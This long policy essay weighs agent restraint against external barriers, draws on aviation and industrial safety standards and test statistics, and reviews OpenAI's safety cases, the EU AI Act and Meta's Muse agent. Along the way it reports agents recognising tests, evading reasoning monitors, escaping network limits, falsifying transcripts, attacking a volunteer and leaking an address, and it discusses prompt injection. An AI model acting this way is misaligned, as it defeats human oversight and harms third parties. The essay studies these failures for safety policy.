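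Their best argument is that an agent's restraint in a test says little about its restraint in deployment if the agent knows it is being tested. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests. Thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so equal scores from one model to the next would mean that the newer model behaved worse. AISI's results complicate this, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes behaved worse when it suspected a simulation. In either case, the test measures how the agent behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

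Reading the model's written reasoning might reveal the difference, but this check is getting weaker. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that, under adversarial conditions, models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows ability more than tendency. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading them in some tests. According to Outlook Business' *GPT-6 Astra Explained*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that alignment might not advance as fast as intelligence.

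Restraint also gives little protection against prompt injection, because hidden text can trick even an agent that would never steal. And a developer can change the model at any time, which leaves the shop with test results only for the old version.

Organisations should therefore not rely on an agent's restraint where one lapse would cause serious harm and nothing else would prevent that harm. This does not mean that restraint is worthless or that outside barriers are enough.

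### The case against relying on barriers

Barriers fail too, and capable models are getting better at finding weaknesses in them. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with the security firm SpecterOps and hardened with help from the NCSC. AISI had not planted any weaknesses for the agents to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

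The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models' safeguards were also off. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The agents were also breaking into a network rather than out of a sandbox. But either defence has to hold against an attacker that can keep trying for days at little cost. An engineer who trusted a barrier in the spring because Sol couldn't get through it would have had to test it again in the autumn.

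Monitoring alone is not enough to contain an agent. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot through a hole in its network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours, according to Mint. AISI warned that sandboxing and monitoring might become less reliable as models improve.

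The July incident shows a more basic problem. A barrier can block an ability, but many jobs require abilities that are harmless or harmful depending on how the agent uses them. AISI could have blocked the internet, though this would have made its tests somewhat less realistic. A shop whose agent answers customers can't block email, so what the agent writes still depends partly on its own judgement.

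### Requiring both

Restraint and barriers protect against different failures, and each makes the other more effective. A more restrained agent attacks a barrier less often, so fewer attacks get through. Suppose a barrier fails in one of every 100 runs in which an agent attacks it. At the attack rates from AISI's ten hardest scenarios, an agent would get through in about 52 of every 10,000 runs without the explicit sentence about scope, and in about 8 with it.

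That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that attacks are independent. A hole in a network stays open after the first agent finds it, and agents at OpenAI and AISI left information for one another. With enough attempts, agents will find almost any hole. This is a reason to want few attempts as well as a strong barrier. It is also why a good record of restraint should never lead anyone to weaken the barrier.

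Where someone can limit the harm an agent could do, as with payments, deletions and access to other networks, the minimum condition should be a barrier outside the model. An engineer can test such a barrier before launch, and it works even when the agent has been deceived. No one can set a firm limit on the harm from messages, web browsing and commands that can do almost anything, so for these the developer should also have to show before release that the agent exercises restraint. The deployer should still give the agent only the access the job requires.

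Restraint can be a minimum condition only if there is a test that an agent either passes or fails. The developer could set the scenarios, the number of runs and the pass mark before testing begins, and publish them with the results. The scenarios should include both ordinary work and situations that tempt the agent, because Astra and Sol ranked in opposite orders on the two. An outside body should choose some of the scenarios and keep them secret, so that the developer can't train the model to pass them. The developer should report results with the model's safeguards on, as customers will use it, and off, as testers will. A pass would show only that the agent met the standard in those tests. It would not prove that the agent never oversteps, and a few hundred clean runs could not show that it does so very rarely.

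The pass mark also has to be absolute. OpenAI's known reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was how it compared with the previous model, and the passages thezvi quotes from the GPT-6.2 card compare that model with GPT-6 Astra. A comparison is useful for detecting a sudden decline, but it lets a developer release a model about as bad as the last one. GPT-6 Astra carried out full attacks in 29.2 per cent of AISI's simulated runs, so matching it is a weak reason to release any agent with open internet access.

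If a model fails a test of restraint, the developer could still release it without the tools involved in the failure. For example, it could draft emails for a shop's staff to send. The shop would save less time than it had hoped, but staff could delete a bad draft before a customer reads it.

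## Aircraft, hazardous plant and the amount of evidence required

A developer that tests an agent's restraint must decide how many runs without a failure are enough, which depends on how rare failures need to be. Aircraft makers and the operators of chemical plants and nuclear sites have faced the same question for decades. They work out how bad a failure would be, set a limit on how often it may happen, and collect evidence that the limit holds. For the worst failures, no test can supply enough evidence.

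### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades failures in an airliner's systems by their effect on the flight, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. According to *AC 25.1309-1*, a major failure condition must occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours on average, and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from guidance. The regulations require a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen during the total operational life of all aircraft of that type, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The two standards are reasonably consistent. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, they accumulate 60 million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 6 per cent chance of occurring at all.

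Engineers derived the figure from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The engineers assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The 100 was a round guess, but it made the target usable, because a manufacturer could analyse one failure condition at a time.

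The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. The FAA counts several faults as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent. For example, two computers that share a power supply are not independent. By this rule, a refund agent and a second agent that checks its work would count as one safeguard if they ran on the same model, because the same hidden text might fool both.

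Some failures stay hidden until something else goes wrong. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the old rules could allow an aircraft to have a hidden fault that would cause a disaster if one more fault occurred. Since September 2024, applicants for a new certificate have had to limit the likelihood of such combinations. Knight Capital had a hidden fault of this kind, because its $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. A shop that caps refunds therefore has to test the cap regularly, since a broken cap causes no trouble until the shop needs it.

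### Levels for software

The aviation industry's standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets a level according to the worst failure condition the software could contribute to, and the level determines how much work the developer must do and document. The industry doesn't assign a failure rate to software, because a software error is present from the start and appears whenever certain inputs trigger it. Engineers can measure a failure rate for a part that wears out, such as a valve, by counting how often parts of that type fail.

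| Worst failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | No strict limit | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 |

At level A, someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives. The developer must trace the code back to written requirements, and the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Nobody can measure how often the software fails, so regulators accept this careful work as a substitute.

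A language model can't meet these objectives as now written. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can trace any one of them to a requirement such as "never refund more than the customer paid". An engineer could trace every line of the program that enforces the shop's refund cap, which may be only a few dozen lines long.

### Safety integrity levels in industrial plant

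Chemical plants and many factories use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Under this standard, each safety function, such as closing a valve when a tank is nearly full, gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The level limits how often a function may fail when needed if it acts only occasionally, or its dangerous failures per hour if it works continuously.

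| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The operator works out how reliable a safety device must be from how often it can tolerate the harm. Suppose a tank's ordinary control system would overfill it once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate a spill once in 5,000 years. The shut-off valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

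Under the standard, an operator may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless its makers built it as a safety system, so even an operator with an excellent control system has to fit the valve. A shop could treat its agent the same way, by assuming that it will sometimes request a bad refund and applying the strict requirement to the cap. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 and above.

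### The safety case and where it came from

Makers of driverless cars borrowed the safety case from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument should be "defensible", which implies that others will challenge it. Industry has accepted safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025).

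Safety cases developed largely in response to disasters. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, Britain began to license nuclear sites, and operators had to justify the sites' safety in writing to an inspectorate. Offshore oil operators came under a similar requirement after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump, and the gas that escaped caught fire.

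Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that the existing detailed rules and inspections had not made the operator examine its own hazards. In 1990 he recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. An operator could then run an installation only if the regulator had accepted its safety case.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. The people who wrote it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A good reviewer would have assumed it was unsafe and looked for the hazard they had missed.

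*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developers of the most capable models, but not to businesses that build products on those models. A shop would therefore have to make its own case that its refund agent is safe. The shop might claim that no more than 2,000 euros can leave its account in a day, and support this with the payment company's contract and a record of refused test payments.

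### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has a probability p of failing on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, a tester can ask which p would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an agent handling 300 emails a day would fail almost once a day. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

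The same formula applies to failure rates per hour. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would take about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no feasible amount of testing could confirm such low failure rates, and neither could statistical models that extrapolate from the errors found so far. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 hours and their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But in an earlier experiment with 27 versions of one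 program, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Confirming that the versions were independent enough would take about as much testing as confirming the target failure rate directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), but asked what a clean record says about the future. If a tester has no other information, the chance that a system that has worked for t hours will work for another s hours is roughly

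t ÷ (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so an agent with 1,000 clean runs has about an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a failure. A tester can justify more confidence only with other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini showed that for a target of one in a billion, nearly all the confidence would have to come from that other evidence.

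The same calculation can be done for road deaths, a much more common failure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

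Waymo's study covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the 275 million, so it couldn't have settled whether Waymo's taxis kill fewer people. Its researchers learned more by counting serious injuries, which are more common than deaths. A shop can likewise learn more by counting the payments its cap blocks, which are far more frequent than the losses the cap prevents.

### Why agents need more than a clean record

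The formula assumes that future tasks will resemble those in the test. If the shop tests its agent on 1,000 complaints about kettles and then starts to sell children's toys, the results are weak evidence of how it will handle complaints from parents. Testing the agent on 1,000 nearly identical complaints also provides less evidence than 1,000 independent tests.

Strictly speaking, each model update also resets the count of clean runs to zero. A maker of aircraft software can show which lines a change affected and repeat only the relevant tests, but a small round of extra training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. At 300 emails a day, the shop would need ten days to collect 3,000 clean runs. It could manage that twice a year, but it would be a nuisance if the model changed every fortnight.

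Attackers are the biggest problem for the calculation. A wording that fools the agent might appear by chance in one email in ten million, too rarely for any realistic test to include it, but a thief who discovers it can put it in every email they send. The shop's losses then depend on how hard the wording is to find and what the agent can do once fooled, not on the failure rate among ordinary emails.

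Finally, the evidence from test runs depends on testers recognising failures. A tester who read only the transcripts would have seen nothing wrong with the agents that falsified them in OpenAI's tests. If a tester misses half of all failures, 1,000 runs with no observed failures provide about as much evidence as 500 runs in which every failure would have been caught.

Despite these problems, the formula is useful for deciding which requirements testing can support. Suppose the refund agent handles 15,000 cases a year. The shop might accept 15 mistaken refunds a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 varied test cases without a failure would support that. It might accept only one case a century in which the agent tells a customer that a dangerous product is safe. That is 1 in 1.5 million cases, which would take 4.5 million test cases without a failure to support. No shop will run that many,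 so a person still has to read replies about product safety before the agent sends them.

Long tasks are also expensive to test. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened network cost $168, so at that rate 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars and 3 million about half a billion.

### What certification missed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

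MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. The rule against single failures should have prevented this, but the rule applies to catastrophic conditions, and Boeing had graded an unintended activation in normal flight as merely "major". The grade depended on two things that turned out to be wrong:

- Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with a result he considered catastrophic.
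- During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. It did not fully reassess the danger afterwards.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without the alarms that a failed sensor also set off. The pilots who crashed therefore had much more to deal with than the pilots in the tests. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

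After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more such accidents over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later. When the MAX returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and could activate only once per event.

Boeing's engineers put the failure in the wrong row of the table, and every later requirement followed from that mistake, so better arithmetic would not have fixed it. A shop could make the same mistake by grading its agent's wrong safety advice as a customer service problem, or by assuming that an employee with 300 requests to approve will notice the bad one. FAA's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) implements an instruction from Congress to emphasise clear documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond.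 An agent's deployer could likewise measure how long its staff take to notice a planted mistake, and use that time in its safety case.

### Should agents meet comparable standards?

The best reason to hold agents to the standards of aircraft or chemical plants is that the people they harm never accepted the risk. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's tests, just as people who live near a refinery do not agree to an explosion. It makes no difference to the victims whether a valve or a language model caused the harm. Setting a safety target in advance also prevents a developer from deciding afterwards what was good enough, which OpenAI was able to do with GPT-6.1 Astra.

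However, a general-purpose agent is harder to set numerical targets for than a pump, because it has neither a single job nor a known set of ways to fail. Nobody can therefore divide an overall target among its failure conditions as aircraft engineers did. Carmakers' methods run into the same difficulty with language models. The unit for a target is also unclear, since an hour of an agent's work may contain three actions or three thousand. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* makes the related point that established engineering standards depend on a high degree of control over systems and their environments, and that AI undermines this control.

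This objection is right about the model. Anyone who claimed that a language model fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours would be making the number up. Aviation doesn't require such a figure even for ordinary software. But the barriers around the model, such as the refund cap, can still be given a failure rate.

Splitting the problem also reduces the evidence needed. Suppose 1,000 clean runs show that the agent requests a forbidden payment at most 3 times in 1,000 cases, and 3,000 varied test requests, which a computer can send in an afternoon, show that the cap fails at most once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a forbidden payment gets through at most about 3 times in a million cases. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole system would take about a million clean runs.

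The saving disappears under attack, because a thief who has fooled the agent can make it request a forbidden payment every time. The shop should therefore count only the cap as a safeguard against thieves. If the agent has any way to change the cap, the shop should count the agent and the cap as a single safeguard.

If the deployer can't estimate a failure rate for any barrier, as with email and open web browsing, it may have to leave the agent disconnected. The nuclear and aviation industries would regard that as normal, because they don't operate equipment without first making a safety argument that covers its worst failures.

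### Europe's work on machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to extend aviation's methods to systems that learn from data. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It acknowledges that engineers may not be able to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as they do for conventional systems.

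EASA demands evidence of how the system learned as well as how it performs. The developer has to show how it selected and labelled the data, that the data represent the conditions of use, and that the model can handle new cases and small disturbances. This evidence applies within a declared operational domain, much like a driverless car's. EASA suggests that regulators also ask what the system should not be used for and whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases.

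EASA sorts AI into levels by the relationship between the system and the person who uses it:

- **Level 0:** the system collects and analyses information with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** it assists a person who decides.
- **Level 2:** it makes decisions or acts under a person's oversight.
- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

In November 2025 EASA published a first set of proposed specifications, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety, according to its page on the proposal. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. A refund agent that pays without approval would be at level 3. Aviation, which has certified machines for a century,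 has therefore started with AI that a person supervises, while companies in other fields already let agents act alone.

EASA also distinguishes between tools by whether people check their output. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody independently verifies all of its output, but it needs evidence in proportion to the risk if people rely on unchecked output in safety-related work. By this standard, an agent that drafts replies for staff could start with little evidence, provided that staff actually check the drafts. EASA cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong.

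The agency has no settled method for large language models, the technology behind most agents. It listed them among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at a separate event that September.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

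Several requirements in the guidelines respond to the year's failures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines tell developers to attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, store transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and monitor agents live. Developers should also track how often a model detects that it is in a test, and set thresholds that block the run. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the case in their performance reviews.

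Requiring staff only to acknowledge an alert is a weak condition, since OpenAI's staff responded to the alert of 27 June and still let the run continue. A stronger rule would also require an explanation and a second person's agreement.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would still not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, which was also the problem with the Nimrod. He wanted attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even when a barrier stops it. That would give developers more data, just as a carmaker learns more from injuries than from deaths.

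The September guidelines covered only training. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers. It also said that training should run without live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the new containment. OpenAI says these changes have slowed its releases.

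They still lack an outside regulator who can refuse approval, which Cullen considered an essential part of the safety case. The reviewers OpenAI names are its own managers, an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. Boeing's employees also knew their aircraft better than any outsider, yet they graded MCAS wrongly. The post gives no maximum failure rate either, so a reader can't tell how much evidence would have been too little.

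At the end of November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text but not how often it fails. A developer could use perplexity to decide when to demand stronger evidence, as the word "catastrophic" is used for an aircraft system. The developer would still have to state how often the monitoring may miss a dangerous action and run enough tests to support that claim. For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the monitoring would have to catch every one of about 3,000 varied attempts.

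## European and British law applied to agents

Unlike OpenAI's internal reviewers, regulators in the European Union and Britain are independent of the companies that launch AI agents and have legal powers over them. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists requirements that certain systems must meet before they go on sale. Britain has no equivalent act. Its regulators apply existing consumer, data protection and financial law, and urge companies to talk to them before a launch.

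### Where agents fit in the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. The definition covers machine-based systems that work with varying levels of autonomy and can influence physical or virtual environments. A company's duties depend on what the system is for and which model it runs on.

The EU AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education, policing, border control and essential services such as credit.

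The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which are heaviest for models that might pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. They cover companies such as OpenAI, but not a shop that pays to use one of their models.

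### One agent in two jobs

Suppose the kitchen shop opens a branch in Dublin and so comes under the Act. Its agent reads complaints and pays refunds of up to 200 euros. Customer service is not on the list, so the agent is not high-risk. The shop has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. It also has to support AI literacy among the staff who run the agent, a duty that the omnibus amendments of 2026 softened, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The Act does not require a cap on refunds.

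The shop then advertises a warehouse job, receives 400 applications, and gives the same agent access to the recruitment inbox to pick the best 40. The agent is now a high-risk system, even though it sends no messages and spends no money, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems meant to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks, such as putting applications into a standard format. That exception never covers systems that profile people, and picking the best 40 applicants almost certainly counts as profiling.

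The shop may also have become the agent's "provider", the party that carries most of the duties. This happens when a business takes a system sold for an ordinary purpose and uses it for a high-risk one. A small shop would do better to buy a screening product whose maker has already met those duties. As a user of that product, the shop would have to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system.

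The Act therefore regulates an agent that sorts applications much more strictly than one that pays out money. This is defensible because a bad refund mostly costs the shop, which chose to take the risk, while a rejected applicant had no say and may never find out why. But an agent can harm outsiders while doing a job that is not on the list. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how, in February 2026, a volunteer rejected a software contribution from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer.

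### What a high-risk agent must satisfy

Before it sells a screening agent, the provider has to meet requirements of several kinds:

- **Risk management:** the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from misuse, and reduces them. It tests the system against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand, and keeps the process going for as long as the system is in use.
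- **Data and documentation:** it checks its training and test data for gaps and bias, and writes technical documentation and instructions.
- **Logging:** the system automatically records events, so that somebody can later trace what it did.
- **Human oversight:** the person in charge can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- **Accuracy and robustness:** the system performs at an "appropriate" level, which the provider declares in the instructions, and copes with errors and faults.
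- **Cybersecurity:** the system resists outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses.

The Act leaves it to providers and technical standards to set numerical limits on errors, such as how many good applicants a screening agent may wrongly reject. Aviation guidance, by contrast, specifies how often a system may fail.

Oversight can also be merely nominal. If the shop's manager reads only the 40 applications the agent selected, nobody can reverse a mistake among the other 360. The provider could design the product to also show the manager 20 randomly chosen rejected applications. If five of those look better than some of the chosen 40, the manager knows not to trust the ranking.

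### Who checks, and when they must check again

For most purposes on the list, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. An outside body must take part in assessing some biometric systems, and many products whose own safety laws already require one. The screening agent could therefore go on sale without anyone outside the company having examined it.

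Knight Capital also assessed its own controls and missed the gap that ruined it. A provider under the AI Act must at least produce documents that an authority can demand, and it risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But an authority would probably look at the documents only after something had gone wrong.

A provider may also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk because its task is narrow. The European Commission wanted to end the registration requirement for such systems, but that change was dropped during the legislative process, according to Mondaq. The provider must still document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see the documentation.

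After a "substantial modification", the provider must repeat the assessment. The Act defines this as a change that was not planned in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Suppose the maker of the screening agent adds a tool that emails rejections straight to applicants. The manager can no longer correct a mistake before the applicant hears of it, so the change affects human oversight and probably calls for a new assessment. If the system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A customer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system.

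The definition is harder to apply when the underlying model changes. A newer model may do the same job with the same tools and still behave differently under pressure, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's simulations. The maker of the screening agent can't know whether the change affects compliance until it repeats at least some of its tests.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The omnibus moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as the screening agent, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems built into regulated products is now 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Machinery gets its AI requirements through its own regulation. Until December 2027, only other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, apply to the shop's use of its agent to screen applicants. A system already on sale when the duties begin must meet them only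 if its design later changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early.

### Five gaps, and a disagreement about rogue systems

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, in five areas.

They first argue that measuring accuracy assumes a right answer, which many tasks given to agents don't have, such as allocating housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. They also find the Act's idea of robustness too narrow, because it concentrates on technical back-ups and neglects goals that shift gradually over long use. The first problem also applies to the screening agent, since nobody can say which 40 applicants are correct. Its maker could still measure parts of the job, such as how often the agent misreads a forklift licence.

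They point out that only model developers have to address the risk of someone using an agent for cyberattacks. They add that makers of agents have general cybersecurity duties, but that the attacks named in the Act do not include prompt injection. This second complaint seems overstated, because the Act's list includes inputs designed to make a model err, which fairly describes white text in a CV that tells the agent to rank it first. A short clarification in a technical standard could settle the point.

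The privacy gap is more serious. The Act's rules on data assume a fixed dataset that a provider can check before launch, but an agent keeps collecting information after launch and carries it from one setting to another. The Dublin agent reads complaints and job applications. If it remembers that an applicant once sent an angry complaint, the shop is judging her on something that no check of the training data could have found.

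Gardhouse and Oueslati treat the advantage that agents give to people who can afford them as an equity issue, but this is more a problem of social policy than a condition for launch. They also criticise the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some organisations must complete before using a high-risk system. The requirement leaves out private employers, so the shop would not have to do an assessment for its applicants. The assessment is also done only periodically, although an agent's behaviour may change between reviews.

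The last gap concerns oversight. The Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. An agent that has placed orders and sent payments may have no safe state to return to, and it may act too fast for a person to intervene. Gardhouse and Oueslati want more emphasis on automated logging and software that detects unusual behaviour. The Act does require logs, but mainly so that people can trace what happened afterwards.

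They want the technical standards for high-risk systems, which as of May were due in late 2026, to cover agents explicitly, and they do not ask for a new law. They also want the Commission's AI Office to tell model developers how to assess the agents that others will foreseeably build on their models, how to guard against loss of control, and who is responsible when agents together cause harm even though no single output is harmful.

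Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, believes the existing Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. She disagrees with the two critics less than it appears, since all three would work within the Act. Her view is reasonable for models on the market, whose developers must already reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It is harder to defend for the 2026 breaches, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. The exemption seems to cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was testing that model in a sandbox. A lawyer could argue that an agent loose on the internet is in real-world conditions, but the exemption was not written with escapes in mind.

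### Muse comes to Britain

Muse, Meta's personal agent, can shop, send emails, chase refunds and renew car insurance. It launched in the United States in September 2026 and had more than 10 million downloads by its British launch on 24 November, according to Seers (2026) in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*.

Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes Muse's controls. Users choose which apps to connect and can, for example, let Muse read their email but not send any. They must approve every purchase. For other tasks, they can give standing permission and decide how long it lasts. A separate security agent checks Muse's actions and the information it sends out against the user's permissions. Passwords stay in a store that the model can't see, and Muse keeps a record of everything it does.

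Much of this follows the advice in the government guides, though the description comes from Meta, which sells the product. Meta does not say whether the security agent runs on the same model as Muse. If it does, one hidden instruction might work against both. Muse also connects automatically to Facebook, Instagram and Threads if the user already keeps those accounts together in Meta's account centre, a default that is hard to reconcile with least privilege.

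In Canada, Muse had also given out the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller. A spending limit would not have prevented this, and nobody can take back an address once a stranger has it. To prevent such a disclosure, the agent would have to get approval each time it shared personal details, or have no means of sending an address.

Meta's own staff had also raised concerns. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* cites a Reuters report that Muse had sent one message containing random bank account balances. Most of the problems Reuters described apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

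### What the British regulators obtained

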